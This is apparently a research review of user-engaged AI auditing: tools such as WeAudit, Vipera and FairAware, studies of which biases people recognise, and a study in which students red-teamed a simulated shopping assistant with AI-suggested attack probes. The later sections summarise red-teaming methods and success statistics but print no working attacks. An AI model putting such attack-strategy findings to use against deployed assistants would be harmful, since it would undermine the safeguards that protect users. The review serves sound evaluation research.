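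Pairing outputs lets users compare results with almost no effort, but only for two prompts. Users can see that lawyers and cleaners look different in the pictures, but not whether the pictures are fair to either group. An apparent difference in one pair might also disappear in the next batch. The discussion stage can correct for this if other people repeat the test. Readers can also use that stage to ask about missing details, which the workshop groups in the study by DeVos and colleagues could not do.

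Forty-five students took part in the main evaluation. They had ten minutes of onboarding and saw worked examples before auditing for 40 minutes. They could also use the discussion forum over the next three weeks. The study produced 164 reports, between three and four per student. Deng and colleagues found that students relied on the worked examples, so the examples may have anchored them.

These conditions weaken WeAudit as a test of the case for tools. The onboarding was only five minutes shorter than the lesson on fairness that Solyst and colleagues gave teenagers. The students had both the onboarding and the interface, so the effect of the interface cannot be separated from that of the onboarding. The students were also taking part in a study, and someone who comes across WeAudit after a strange result might not stay for 50 minutes.

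Deng and colleagues also consulted industry practitioners who work on generative AI. The practitioners' feedback was broadly favourable and indicated that WeAudit helped users present findings in a form they could act on. The form matters because an engineer cannot reproduce a problem from a report that says only that some pictures are "biased". But a practitioner can find a report clear and usable without knowing whether its claim is true or how common the problem is.

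Four months later, 15 of the 17 people who answered a follow-up survey said their awareness had changed. Few auditing studies measure effects after so long. However, the 17 were well under half of the 45 participants, and people whose views had changed may have been more willing to reply. If no one else's awareness had changed, the true share would be one third. The changes were also self-reported. The result suggests that auditing with a tool can make a lasting impression, but it doesn't show that users could set better goals without the tool.

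### Counting across many pictures

WeAudit users mostly examine small sets of outputs. Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) set out in *Vipera* to help people examine larger ones. They first interviewed five people with auditing experience, who said the usual method was "just looking at the images", often about ten at a time. One was more systematic and generated around 30 pictures for each of ten occupations, then had an AI model record the demographics. The non-developers preferred small sets but would look at more if the first pictures seemed wrong.

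Vipera organises the objects in pictures and their features into a tree called a scene graph. Suppose an auditor asks an image generator for 15 pictures with the prompt "a cinematic photo of a doctor". A language model looks at four of them and drafts a small tree, whose foreground and background branches might include "doctor" and "medical equipment". The auditor can then add "gender" beneath "doctor" and list its possible values. Another language model labels every picture accordingly, and a bar chart shows the totals. Clicking through the tree prompts the auditor to consider parts of the picture they might otherwise overlook.

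The auditor can also ask Vipera for suggestions. In one type, Vipera shows two noticeably different pictures and suggests a feature to check, such as whether the doctor has a stethoscope. In the other, it suggests a new prompt with a word or phrase replaced, for example "nurse" instead of "doctor". If the auditor accepts the new prompt, Vipera applies the same checks to the new pictures and puts the results next to the old ones. This lets auditors come close to changing one thing at a time, even if they don't know that rule.

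Twenty students and four experts tested Vipera. The students rated their familiarity with AI auditing at about 3 out of 5 on average, so they were not beginners. Each participant used three versions of the software for 15 minutes each. They all began with a basic version, then half used a version with only the scene graph and half used one with only the suggestions, and everyone finished with the full version. They all started from a prompt the researchers had chosen because it was likely to reveal problems, such as "a couple on their wedding day", so the study did not test how users decide where to look.

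| Version | Bookmarks per prompt | Features proposed by the model | Prompts written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.2 | – | – |
| Scene graph only | 1.2 | – | – |
| Suggestions only | 0.9 | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| Full Vipera | 0.8 | 78.4% | 50.8% |

Participants checked more features with every guided version than with the basic one, and the most with the full version. They also tried more prompts when they had suggestions. But they bookmarked fewer charts and pictures. Huang and colleagues used the number of bookmarks as a rough measure of how many insights participants had. The researchers think the suggestions shifted people's effort from recording findings to exploring.

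The order of the versions is another possible explanation. By the time participants reached the full version, they had already spent half an hour on the same topic and made the obvious findings. Practice may also have helped them check more features. Huang and colleagues kept the order fixed because people who saw the full version first might have judged the simpler ones by what they lacked. That concern is reasonable, but the fixed order mixes the effect of the guidance with the effect of experience.

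Participants rated their own performance higher with the full version than with the basic one (*p* = .040 after correction for multiple comparisons). The published *p*-values match one-sided tests, which count only evidence that Vipera helped. With two-sided tests, the corrected figure would be about .08, above the usual threshold of .05. The evidence is stronger for mental demand. The 12 people who tried the suggestions without the scene graph found the work much less mentally demanding than with the basic version, and this result holds for either kind of test. But these ratings are self-reports, and nobody scored the quality of what participants found.

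Participants were divided on the scene graph. One realised that a picture could be broken down into separate elements instead of being judged as a whole. Others found the graph hard to learn, and two felt that it pressured them and restricted how they worked. Some participants said that the suggestions became repetitive. Two complained that suggested prompts changed too much of the original wording, which made the results hard to compare, even though the software was supposed to make fair tests easy.

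The participants' reports show why checking more features does not necessarily produce a better audit goal. Nearly everyone wrote a good deal about picture quality, such as distorted faces, floating dishes or a hand with six fingers, though some also reported racial bias or a lack of variety among the people shown. One participant commented on race and image quality when using the basic version, then noted the limited range of picnic-blanket colours with the scene graph, and with the full version that every picture was taken from the front. These observations are accurate, but it is hard to see how the blanket colours could harm anyone. Vipera makes features easy to count but does not prompt auditors to explain why they matter.

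Many participants noticed mistakes in the automatic labels, but only about half tried to correct them or have the pictures labelled again, and many ended up trusting wrong results. An auditor interviewed before the study had estimated that labelling models were right only about 90% of the time. At that rate, if all 100 pictures showed men, the chart could show around ten women. A few participants misunderstood what they were auditing and criticised Vipera's own components in their reports.

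Tools like IndieLabel and Vipera reduce what users need to know about the system they are auditing, but users still need to know when to doubt the tool. IndieLabel users need to remember that the ratings in the chart are predictions of their opinions. Vipera users need to check the labels against the pictures and keep looking at the pictures directly. One of the four experts relied heavily on direct inspection and found it very effective. He said if he had started with one of the versions that offered suggestions, he would probably have just followed them.

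## What decides which biases users recognise

Two people using Vipera can look at the same chart and disagree about whether it shows a bias. One may know more about algorithms, or have encountered more bias, either personally or through friends and the news. They may also hold different beliefs about what the world is like and what a system ought to show. The evidence suggests that beliefs and exposure to bias matter more than knowledge of algorithms, which weakens the case for improving audits mainly by teaching people about algorithms. But most of this evidence comes from studies of image search, and much of it concerns how people judge a bias that researchers had already found, which is easier than finding one.

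### What participants drew on

DeVos and colleagues interviewed 23 people, 22 of whom had existing knowledge or beliefs that affected how they searched for bias and interpreted results. Seventeen referred to bias they had experienced or heard about. Eleven drew on their own identity, 11 on the experiences of people they knew, and 12 on films, news and other media. Many drew on more than one of these. Being plus-size led one participant to think about body size when looking at pictures of a "group of people". The same participant objected to the pictures of "thugs" partly because their partner is Black.

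These figures suggest that people can recognise harms that do not affect them directly if they have heard about those harms from someone else. But DeVos and colleagues counted how many people mentioned each source, so the figures do not show what those people would have missed without it.

Eighteen participants also had folk theories, some of which excused the results. One participant who found little variety blamed their own brief search and said, "If I took the time, I'd probably find some." Someone who thinks this way may see the pattern but has no complaint about the system.

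The researchers asked applicants how familiar they were with algorithms but did not report whether the more familiar participants found different biases. There were too few participants for such a comparison to be very informative.

### Opposite verdicts on similar results

Participants disagreed about the results of the search for "beautiful woman". One had expected everybody to be represented, probably, and decided after looking at the pictures that they were, "as far as race goes". Many others complained about a lack of racial variety, including one who could not see anybody "with different skin tones". Participants ran the search themselves, so their results may have differed somewhat.

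Different pictures do not explain every disagreement. One participant noticed that the pictures presented beauty through makeup but did not consider this a harmful bias, because they felt that women should wear it, a feeling they traced to their mother. Six participants said that beauty is subjective, which left them unsure what a fair set of results would look like. Recognising a bias therefore involves both seeing a pattern and objecting to it.

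Users' beliefs about fairness can decide whether they see a result as biased. In the search for "professor", one participant saw little gender or racial variety but reasoned that the results would be fair if most professors are white men. DeVos and colleagues do not report anyone calling these results unfair, but other participants rejected the reasoning. One pointed out that arrest figures can reflect institutional bias, so results that match the data may still be unfair.

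Thirteen participants judged results by comparing them with their own idea of reality. This works if they know the reality. An Indian participant, for example, could confidently say that the wedding pictures were not accurate for India. But seven participants believed that results should reflect reality, assumed that these results did, and drew conclusions about the world from them. One saw many women and few men in a set of pictures and concluded, "I guess it's a predominantly women's field."

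Someone who reasons like this cannot discover that the pictures misrepresent the field, because the pictures are their only evidence about it. They need evidence from outside the system, such as employment figures.

Skewed results can also change what people believe. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes an experiment in which volunteers estimated how many men and women worked in an occupation. Two weeks later, they saw manipulated image results and answered again. The pictures accounted for 7% of their second estimates. The effect is small, and the researchers did not test whether it lasted, but people often see skewed results.

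Users' attitudes towards the affected group also influence which biases they recognise. Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, measured sexism among crowd workers and found that more sexist people were less likely to detect and report gender bias in image results. A person who reports nothing may have missed the bias, or may have noticed it and thought it normal. Pointing out the pattern helps only people who missed it, so the others would need a different remedy.

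### Who considers a known bias harmful

Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) compared several of these influences in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, a survey of 2,179 adults in the United States. They used screenshots of search results, so people rating the same search saw the same pictures. Each participant rated three sets of results that earlier research had identified as biased, and a neutral set showing flowers or trees. The scale ran from 1 ("totally unharmful bias") to 7 ("totally harmful bias").

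The table gives the percentage of participants who rated each kind of result somewhat, very or totally harmful. In each pair, the first figure is for members of a marginalised group and the second is for everyone else.

| What the results showed | Gender | Sexual orientation | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only men ("professor style" or "doctor") | 69.1 / 45.2 | 67.1 / 56.5 | 54.9 / 61.6 |
| Only heterosexual couples ("weddings" or "romantic couples") | 41.6 / 23.5 | 47.2 / 27.7 | 27.6 / 35.2 |
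| Only white people ("babies" or "CEO") | 74.5 / 56.0 | 75.9 / 61.6 | 62.9 / 66.2 |

Kingsley and colleagues then estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The odds of giving a higher harm rating were 1.6 to 1.9 times as high for people of marginalised genders, depending on the pictures, and 1.25 to 1.84 times as high for people of marginalised sexual orientations. People who had experienced everyday discrimination more often also gave higher ratings. Those with friends or relatives of a marginalised gender or orientation had 1.3 to 1.4 times the odds of giving a higher rating, which supports the idea that people learn about harm from those close to them.

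Participants of marginalised genders also gave higher ratings to pictures that left out gay couples, so people were not simply defending their own group. Sensitivity to one kind of bias may make people more sensitive to others, or some people may choose higher numbers whatever they are rating. Ratings of the flowers and trees could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the published models cover only the biased results.

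The pattern did not hold for race. Participants of marginalised races did not rate any of the three kinds of result as more harmful than other participants did, and they rated the pictures of heterosexual couples as slightly less harmful. Kingsley and colleagues cautiously suggest that public discussion of discrimination may have made people of all races more alert to bias. The table is consistent with this, since every group objected most to the pictures showing only white people. However, the two sets differ in other ways, and the "CEO" pictures showed only men.

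The study also combined all non-white participants into one group and used pictures that left people out, whereas other systems portray people negatively. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) describes an experiment on a system that recognises emotions in faces. When all the unhappy faces in its training data were Black, Black participants considered the system more biased. According to Penn State, most people did not notice the skew unless they belonged to the group that the data portrayed negatively. Belonging to a group may therefore most help people recognise bias when a system demeans that group.

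Another limitation of the survey is that its rating scale assumed that a bias existed, so it measured how seriously people took a bias rather than whether they would have noticed it. Some of the written explanations give better evidence about noticing. The researchers sampled 108 explanations from people who had called a biased result unharmful. In 31 of them, the writer considered the pictures diverse enough, often because they included several races. One person was satisfied with the range of races in the wedding pictures "although there are more straight couples".

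Participants' general statements about their awareness were poor predictors of their harm ratings. Those who said they were "not very aware" of societal bias tended to give higher ratings than those who said they were "very aware". People who saw media coverage of algorithmic bias a few times a year rated two of the three kinds of result as more harmful than people who never saw any, but those who saw it daily did not. The questions about discrimination covered particular kinds of treatment, which may be easier to report accurately than a general level of awareness.

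### Whether knowledge of algorithms helps

Kingsley and colleagues also asked participants how familiar they were with algorithmic systems and found that familiarity had no significant effect on harm ratings. For all three kinds of result, people with any degree of familiarity gave slightly lower ratings than those with none. These differences could easily be due to chance, but familiarity is unlikely to raise ratings much. At the upper end of the 95% confidence intervals, the most familiar participants had about 1.2 times the odds of giving a higher rating than the least familiar, which is still well below the estimated effect of gender.

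These were self-ratings, so they are better evidence of confidence than of knowledge. Knowledge could also make little difference in this task, because people can see that all the doctors are men without knowing how a search engine ranks pictures.

A technical way of thinking may even make people more forgiving. In 47 of the 108 explanations from people who saw no harm, the writer judged the search engine only on whether it had returned relevant pictures. One called it "an innocent, AI-driven search" and said that users who want other results should change the search term. These people did not necessarily know much about algorithms, but they viewed them in a way that ignored social harm. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) similarly hypothesises that people with greater computer literacy will have more realistic expectations and will therefore more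 often see algorithmic decisions as fair.

Researchers have to test users' actual understanding to find out what it contributes. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Participants used FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to different groups. The researchers had generated 10,000 fictional candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they knew the right answers.

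The dashboard reports four measures of fairness. One divides the rate at which a group receives suggestions by the rate for the most favoured group. If 30% of older candidates and 50% of younger ones receive a suggestion, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of discrimination. The dashboard also combines the four measures into an overall score, weighting each by the user's priorities.

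Participants answered nine questions about the dashboard before and after using it, then rated their own understanding. In one task, they chose an attribute, such as gender, and named the group that fared worst. Forty-two of the 70 identified the correct group. Neither test scores nor self-rated understanding predicted who succeeded. The successful participants spent longer on the task and were younger than the others.

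Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people can spot bias without understanding how it is measured, but they point out that the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst. The wrong answers support this explanation. Of the 28 people who did not answer correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute instead of a group. Most of the other 14 were also too vague, and only four named the wrong group. Of the 46 people who named a specific group, 42 were right, so better understanding had little room to improve the results.

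The test also mostly covered the dashboard's overall score, so it did not measure algorithm literacy in general. Scores were low, with a median of 43% after the tasks. Prior familiarity with fairness measures was strongly related to how well people thought they understood the dashboard (ρ = .51) but only weakly to their test scores (ρ = .20). A company that chose auditors for their apparent familiarity could end up with confident people who misread the measures.

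Knowledge of algorithms should matter more when the bias is not visible in the output. To recognise bias in a system's training data, a person needs to understand that skewed examples can produce skewed decisions. The participants in the emotion-recognition research mostly did not make this connection, and judged bias by how the system performed. Telling people about the connection may not be enough. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, found that explaining how algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect on people's views.

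### Separating literacy from identity and education

A simple comparison of people with high and low literacy would be misleading, because awareness of algorithms also varies with gender, age and education. For example, women made up 59% of the unaware group in a Norwegian survey summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

Yet in the study by Kingsley and colleagues, people of marginalised genders were more likely to consider biased results harmful. If researchers compared aware and unaware people without accounting for gender, these tendencies could cancel out and hide a real benefit of literacy. Education could instead make the benefit look larger than it is. If educated people learn about both algorithms and discrimination, a study might credit their knowledge of algorithms when they recognise a bias because they know about discrimination. Kingsley and colleagues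 accounted for gender, race and sexual orientation in their model, but not education.

None of these studies separates the effect of literacy from those of identity and education. Some work on literacy also measures whether people feel they have received an adequate explanation, which they can feel while still missing a bias. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research in which self-assessed AI literacy affected this feeling, called perceived informational fairness.

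A better study would test people's knowledge of algorithms and of social bias separately, record their education and background, and let them explore a system without telling them what is wrong with it. Until someone does this, the best-supported view is that experience of discrimination and contact with affected people make users more likely to take a visible bias seriously. The lesson that changed what teenagers tested is consistent with this view, because it taught them about bias rather than how algorithms work.

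### What 500 people wanted reviewed

Image searches for doctors and weddings are familiar examples of bias. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to less familiar examples, which involve implicit bias in AI agents. These agents carry out tasks and make small decisions for a user. Implicit bias occurs when a model makes different choices for different groups even though it expresses neutral views about them.

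The researchers used a list of everyday activities from the American Time Use Survey to generate situations with two reasonable choices. They then had GPT-5.4 play 20 invented people from each group and recorded what each one chose. The groups differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. If *r<sub>g</sub>* is the share of group *g* that makes a particular choice, the size of the disparity is

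DPD = max *r<sub>g</sub>* − min *r<sub>g</sub>*,

where DPD stands for demographic parity difference. In one situation, a person arriving at a class could take a printed name tag or make their own. All 20 non-binary characters made their own, as did 18 of the 20 women and 10 of the 20 men, so the disparity was 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50.

Alexander and colleagues found 506 cases with a statistically significant disparity. They were searching for disparities and tried again when a situation produced none, so this number does not measure how common such biases are. They showed 306 of the cases to 500 adults in the United States. Participants saw two cases at a time and chose which one reviewers should examine first, making 8,010 choices.

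Two people who saw the same pair made the same choice 52.9% of the time (95% CI 51.0 to 55.1), barely more than the 50% expected if everyone had guessed. If people had split in the same proportion on every pair, the split would have been about 62 to 38.

Combining many weak preferences still produced a pattern. The researchers estimated a priority score for each case from how often people chose it and what they compared it with. Thirty-six cases scored clearly above average and 34 clearly below. Random choices would have produced about 17 such cases in total, so chance may explain roughly a quarter of the 70.

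Several features of the cases were related to their priority:

- **Unanimity.** Participants gave higher priority to cases in which every character in some group made the same choice.
- **Stakes.** They also favoured cases with more serious consequences. One participant chose a case about a rash over the name tags because the rash could be a sign of illness.
- **Size of the disparity.** Larger disparities received higher priority only when the groups differed in political ideology (*r* = .26). For race and gender identity, size made almost no difference.
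- **Area of life.** Whether a case concerned, say, work, shopping or childcare explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority.

The size of the disparity, unanimity, stakes, how common the situation was and the type of group together explained 30% of the variation. Size had a weak effect, which matters for setting audit goals because formal audits often use a numerical threshold to decide what counts as evidence. These participants seem to have paid more attention to what a disparity implied about a group than to its size.

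Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority, even when every character in a group had made the same choice. The name-tag case ranked 276th out of 306. One exception, a case about a stranger at the door, ranked 29th. In that case, 16 of the 20 female characters set off an outdoor siren, compared with 3 of the 20 male characters.

Alexander and colleagues do not know why people gave these cases low priority. They also do not report results by participants' own identity, and a ranking based on everyone's choices can hide a concern that matters greatly to a small group. Non-binary people may have ranked the cases quite differently. The earlier survey gives some reason to suspect this, since the people most likely to object to pictures of only heterosexual couples were those whose sexual orientation the pictures left out.

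### Why a believable stereotype escapes scrutiny

The first 199 participants also explained their choices, and the researchers analysed 451 usable explanations from 88 of them. Although the instructions said that the characters were simulated, in 45 explanations participants treated a disparity as a claim about real people. Participants then seemed to consider whether group membership was a legitimate reason for the choice, and whether the disparity matched what they expected of the group. Their answers led to four readings, shown here with the number of explanations for each.

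| | The disparity matches expectations | It contradicts them, or there are none |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership is not a legitimate reason | Stereotyping (40) | Arbitrary (27) |
| Group membership is a legitimate reason | Realistic (28) | Distorted (51) |

Participants tended to flag disparities they saw as stereotypical, arbitrary or distorted. One person thought it arbitrary for race to affect whether someone is handy. Another thought it a distortion that every liberal character ordered food through an app, which seemed unlikely. They tended to dismiss only disparities they found realistic. One, for example, said they could understand why non-binary people would rather pay at the petrol pump than go inside.

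A familiar stereotype can easily fall into the realistic category because it matches what the person expects. A person who believes the stereotype may also think that the group's nature explains the choice. The same belief can cause a false alarm when a system departs from the stereotype. In one case, male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female characters did, and a participant thought the numbers were wrong because women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure".

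There is little direct evidence for this. Of the 88 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, eight used a stereotype to defend a disparity (in 13 explanations) and seven rejected a disparity because it contradicted a stereotype (in nine explanations). These counts may understate how often believable stereotypes go unchallenged, because the study gave people little occasion to explain why something did not concern them. Only 13 of the 451 explanations were solely about the case the person had passed over, while 389 were about the one they had chosen.

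People also disagreed about which stereotypes were believable. One participant objected that the siren case made women seem scared of anyone at the door, while another said that the women's choice "definitely fits". Participants gave opposing interpretations of 31 cases. They mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of their explanations of cases about race, compared with 7% for gender identity and 5% for political ideology. They more often questioned whether race was a legitimate reason for a choice, which may have kept them from accepting racial stereotypes as realistic.

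Alexander and colleagues suggest asking that question explicitly, for example by asking auditors whether they would want an agent to make decisions for them based on their race. An auditor who found a stereotype believable might still answer no. The researchers have not yet tested whether the question would change what people flag. They also recommend including members of the groups that a case portrays and recording minority objections alongside the overall ranking.

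## Whether suggestions widen an audit or steer it

Anyone who designs an audit for users has to decide how much to suggest. Many people do not know where to begin without suggestions, but those who get them may test only what the designer already had in mind, which the designer could have tested without them. This is a concern with WeAudit's worked examples and with the lesson that turned teenagers' prompts towards identity. It is more pressing when an AI model writes the suggestions, because the model can make new ones at every step and can also propose conclusions from the results.

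### What practitioners said about directing users

Companies faced this problem before AI suggestions were common. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Wesley Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had tried involving users in audits. The practitioners had turned to users partly to make up for their teams' blind spots, but users sometimes misunderstood the task or left out details the teams needed to act.

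Eight practitioners wanted better ways to explain an audit's aims and guide users through it. One thought of giving users a taxonomy of algorithmic harms, but did not know what it would look like for their sentiment analysis product. Another, who worked on image search, wanted to prompt users to change one small word in a query, because this can greatly change the results.

Six feared that guidance would make users think like the company's own team. One of them, who worked on a chatbot, wanted to ask users whether an output was biased against Asians or women, but worried that "our questions might actually bias the users when they are finding biases". That question gives users two parts of an audit goal, the behaviour to look for and the people affected. The advice to change one word tells users how to test but leaves them to choose both parts themselves.

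The researchers also asked practitioners to react to two deliberately extreme ways of organising an audit. In the developer-led version, the company decides what to test, who tests it and how. In the user-led version, users make these decisions and the company only receives the results. One practitioner said that a developer-led audit looks for mistakes in a product, whereas users leading their own audit might conclude that it "shouldn't even exist". A list of suggested tests is unlikely to lead anyone to that conclusion.

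Another practitioner's team guided users without giving them a target. It explained why it had designed its recommender system as it did, and users began to ask whether they wanted to receive recommendations that way at all.

These are practitioners' recollections and opinions, and nobody compared guided users with unguided ones. All 12 practitioners worked in the United States and already cared about harmful AI behaviour. Their fear that guidance narrows what users find is plausible, but the interviews cannot show how often this happens.

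Research on red-teaming instructions gives some idea of how much wording can matter. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from an open invitation to make a system misbehave to a single named risk. They also ran 22,500 simulated attacks with varied instructions. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model being tested. They conclude that "coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery". The attackers were AI models, which are very sensitive to wording, so the size of the effect may differ for people.

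### A shopping assistant tested with and without AI help

The most direct evidence about people comes from Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*. They built a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), which gives a user auditor three AI aids:

- The Scenario Generator suggests messages to send to the system under test.
- The Detector reads the finished conversation and flags possible failures, giving each a type and a level of risk.
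- The Report Generator drafts a report for the auditor to edit and submit.

The auditor chooses which messages to send, decides whether the flags are right, and has the final say on the report.

Seventy-one students from one course at a US university tried HAAC in class. Most had never done red-teaming. They tested a simulated shopping assistant for 12 minutes with all three aids and for 12 minutes with none, trying to find as many failures as they could. About half had the aids first and the rest had them second, so practice should not favour either condition on average.

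The students had some guidance in both rounds, so the study compares a lot of guidance with a little. Before they started, the researchers explained eight types of failure, such as unsafe advice, bias, invented facts and breaches of privacy, and demonstrated one or two attacks.

On average, 4.0% of an auditor's probes (test messages) succeeded without the aids and 14.2% with them, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In total, 11 of 248 probes succeeded without the aids and 51 of 310 with them. In the individual results that Park and colleagues published, nine students had at least one successful probe without the aids, compared with 32 with them.

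Thirty students did better with the aids, six did worse, and the other 35 found nothing in either round. More than half found nothing even with AI help. Suggestions give students something to send, but many of the suggested messages did not expose a failure.

### More methods, much the same goals

An auditor can broaden an audit by trying more methods of exposing problems or by looking for more kinds of problem. Park and colleagues measured the range of methods by counting the attack strategies each student used, and the range of goals by counting the failure types each student's probes were meant to expose. They also counted the product categories students asked about.

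| Average per auditor | Without AI help | With AI help | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 3.5 | 4.4 | 25% |
| Attack strategies | 2.5 | 3.3 | 32% |
| Product categories | 2.5 | 3.1 | 24% |
| Failure types | 2.4 | 2.6 | 8% |

The increases in strategies and product categories were statistically significant. The increase in failure types was borderline (*p* = .051) and not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several measures.

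Some of the increase in strategies came from the software's design. The Scenario Generator offers three suggestions at a time, and its instructions require a different strategy for each. Students also sent a quarter more probes when they had help, which gave them more chances to try something new. The number of strategies rose only slightly faster than the number of probes, and the number of failure types rose much more slowly.

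HAAC's design also helps explain why the goals changed so little. Students chose which failure types to target, and the Scenario Generator then wrote probes for those types. An optional feature could also suggest failure types, but the main suggestions came after students had decided what to look for.

These averages give no sign that the suggestions narrowed students' goals, but the researchers could not have detected a goal missing from their own list. The AI model they used to sort the probes had to assign each one to one of the eight failure types. It could label a strategy "other", but not a failure. If a student suspected a kind of harm that the researchers had not thought of, the data would show it as one of the eight. Companies involve users largely to find such harms, and the study does not show whether suggestions help or hinder users in finding them.

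As a group, the students used every strategy and targeted every failure type in both rounds. With the aids, more students tried each strategy, and the median number of users per strategy rose from 10 to 21.5. Four strategies had three or fewer users without the aids, but every strategy had at least four with them. A company that pools many reports would therefore get more tests of neglected strategies, but no new strategies or failure types.

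Suggestions could broaden each person's audit while narrowing the group's. Suppose ten people each test two subjects that no one else tests, for a total of 20. If a tool's suggestions lead each of them to test three subjects from the same list of five instead, each person covers more subjects, but the group covers at most five. Park and colleagues raise the possibility that repeated use of suggestions will make auditors more alike, but they could not test this in their short sessions.

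### Inspiration and anchoring

Students could ignore the Scenario Generator, and 21 of them never sent a suggested probe. Another 33 sent only suggested probes, and 17 mixed suggested probes with their own.

In a survey afterwards, 24 students said the suggestions had helped them consider attacks they might not otherwise have imagined. One said the time was so short that "I cannot think creatively enough to make a prompt that breaks the agent". Ten said their own prompts were more creative or effective.

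Six students described anchoring. One used a few suggestions and then "started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style". Another wondered whether seeing examples early had limited their thinking. A third student said the suggestions were very helpful when they had no ideas but did little to deepen an idea they already had.

Six out of 71 is probably an undercount. The survey asked which parts of the Scenario Generator were useful, not whether it had changed what people tested, and people can copy an example without noticing. The 24 favourable answers are also uncertain, because people can't be sure what they would have thought of without help.

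Students may have learned from the suggestions as well as copied them. The probes they wrote themselves succeeded 4.4% of the time in the round without AI help and 12.9% of the time in the round with it. Suggested probes succeeded 19.1% of the time, but chance could explain the difference between that rate and the 12.9% for students' own probes. Park and colleagues think that students may have picked up strategies from the suggestions, and one student said that writing prompts became much easier "once I got the hang of it".

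If so, learning and anchoring may both begin when a student copies the form of a suggestion. Copying is useful if the student applies that form to their own concern, but limiting if they also copy the subject. The success rates cannot show which of these happened. They may also reflect the other two aids, which could have changed what students counted as a success.

Habit also steers auditors who work without suggestions. Huang and colleagues added suggestions to Vipera partly because the auditors they interviewed relied on intuition and personal experience, which can keep an audit on familiar problems. They also let users direct the suggestions by choosing keywords or topics, but few participants found this useful, and two described it as demanding. People who most need ideas may not know which keywords to choose.

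Another approach is to suggest how to search but leave the subject to the user. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes an early tool of this kind, AdaTest++, which turns experts' auditing strategies into reusable templates for requesting tests from an AI model. The templates seemed to help AI industry practitioners who tried the tool in think-aloud sessions, but those sessions don't show that the templates would be enough for someone with only a vague suspicion.

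### Who decides what counts as a failure

The Scenario Generator affects what people test. HAAC's other two aids affect what they conclude, and students seldom departed from what these aids produced.

The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 probes that students sent with AI help. Students' failure types matched the Detector's in 264 of those 275 probes, and their severity ratings matched its risk levels in 222. Students rated 43% of these probes as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% in the round without help. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word.

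Only 51 of the 310 probes counted as successes, so the student and the Detector must have agreed on a failure type in at least 213 probes that did not count as successes.

Park and colleagues do not reconcile the two sets of figures, but there are several likely reasons for the gap. The first is how the researchers measured success. They had an AI model, GPT-5.2, extract each student's own conclusion about whether the attack had worked from the student's written reflection and final report. They did not ask experts to judge the assistant's replies. The Detector instead searched the conversation for any vulnerability.

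The Detector probably flagged too much. One student said it "wanted to over report", and another complained that it marked safe conversations as unsafe for trivial reasons. Others valued it for catching problems they had missed.

Agreement on the labels may also mean little. The draft report came with a failure type and a severity that students could edit, so they may have matched the Detector by leaving these unchanged. Some may have used the failure type to record what they had tested rather than what they had found. The round without help supports this idea, since students rated 35 probes as high or critical but had only 11 successes. Their labels often did not match their conclusions, even without the Detector.

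More troublingly, some students may have submitted reports they did not believe. Only 35 probes were not flagged, so at least 115 of the 150 unedited reports covered a flagged probe. Since there were only 51 successes, at least 64 of those reports had no corresponding success. Some of these students may have written in their reflection that the assistant behaved properly, then submitted a draft that described a failure. GPT-5.2 may also have misread some conclusions. The published figures do not show how often either happened.

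The same problem affects the study's main result. After reading a draft that describes a failure, a student can come to see a doubtful reply as a bad one, and the researchers would then record a success. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the rise from 4.0% to 14.2% may partly reflect a change in how students interpreted the replies. They suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which round each came from. The study shows that students reported more failures with AI help, but it doesn't show how many more they found.

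Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people material to think about and help that does part of the thinking for them. An auditor given a suggested probe still has to read the reply and decide what it means, while one given a finished verdict only has to check it, and may skip the check. One student felt more connected to the reports they had written alone, and said that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

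Whether suggestions steer an audit matters to the people who receive the reports. Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. One worried that AI-written probes would "converge upon averages", and another said that "our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents". The practitioners wanted to know how a finding had come about and whether they could repeat the attack after a fix.

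HAAC's dashboard for practitioners shows both judgements when the auditor and the Detector disagree. But if auditors accept nearly every label, the dashboard will show few disagreements, and practitioners cannot tell whether auditors considered the labels carefully or accepted them without much thought. Park and colleagues therefore recommend recording which parts of a report an AI wrote and what the auditor changed.

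### Whether experience changes the effect

The HAAC study cannot test whether experienced auditors benefit less from suggestions and resist them more easily, as might be expected. Park and colleagues say that most students had no red-teaming experience, but they give no number and do not compare students by background, so it is unclear whether the 35 who found nothing were the least experienced. The students were also unusual users, since 46 of the 71 were studying computer science, AI, or software and systems engineering.

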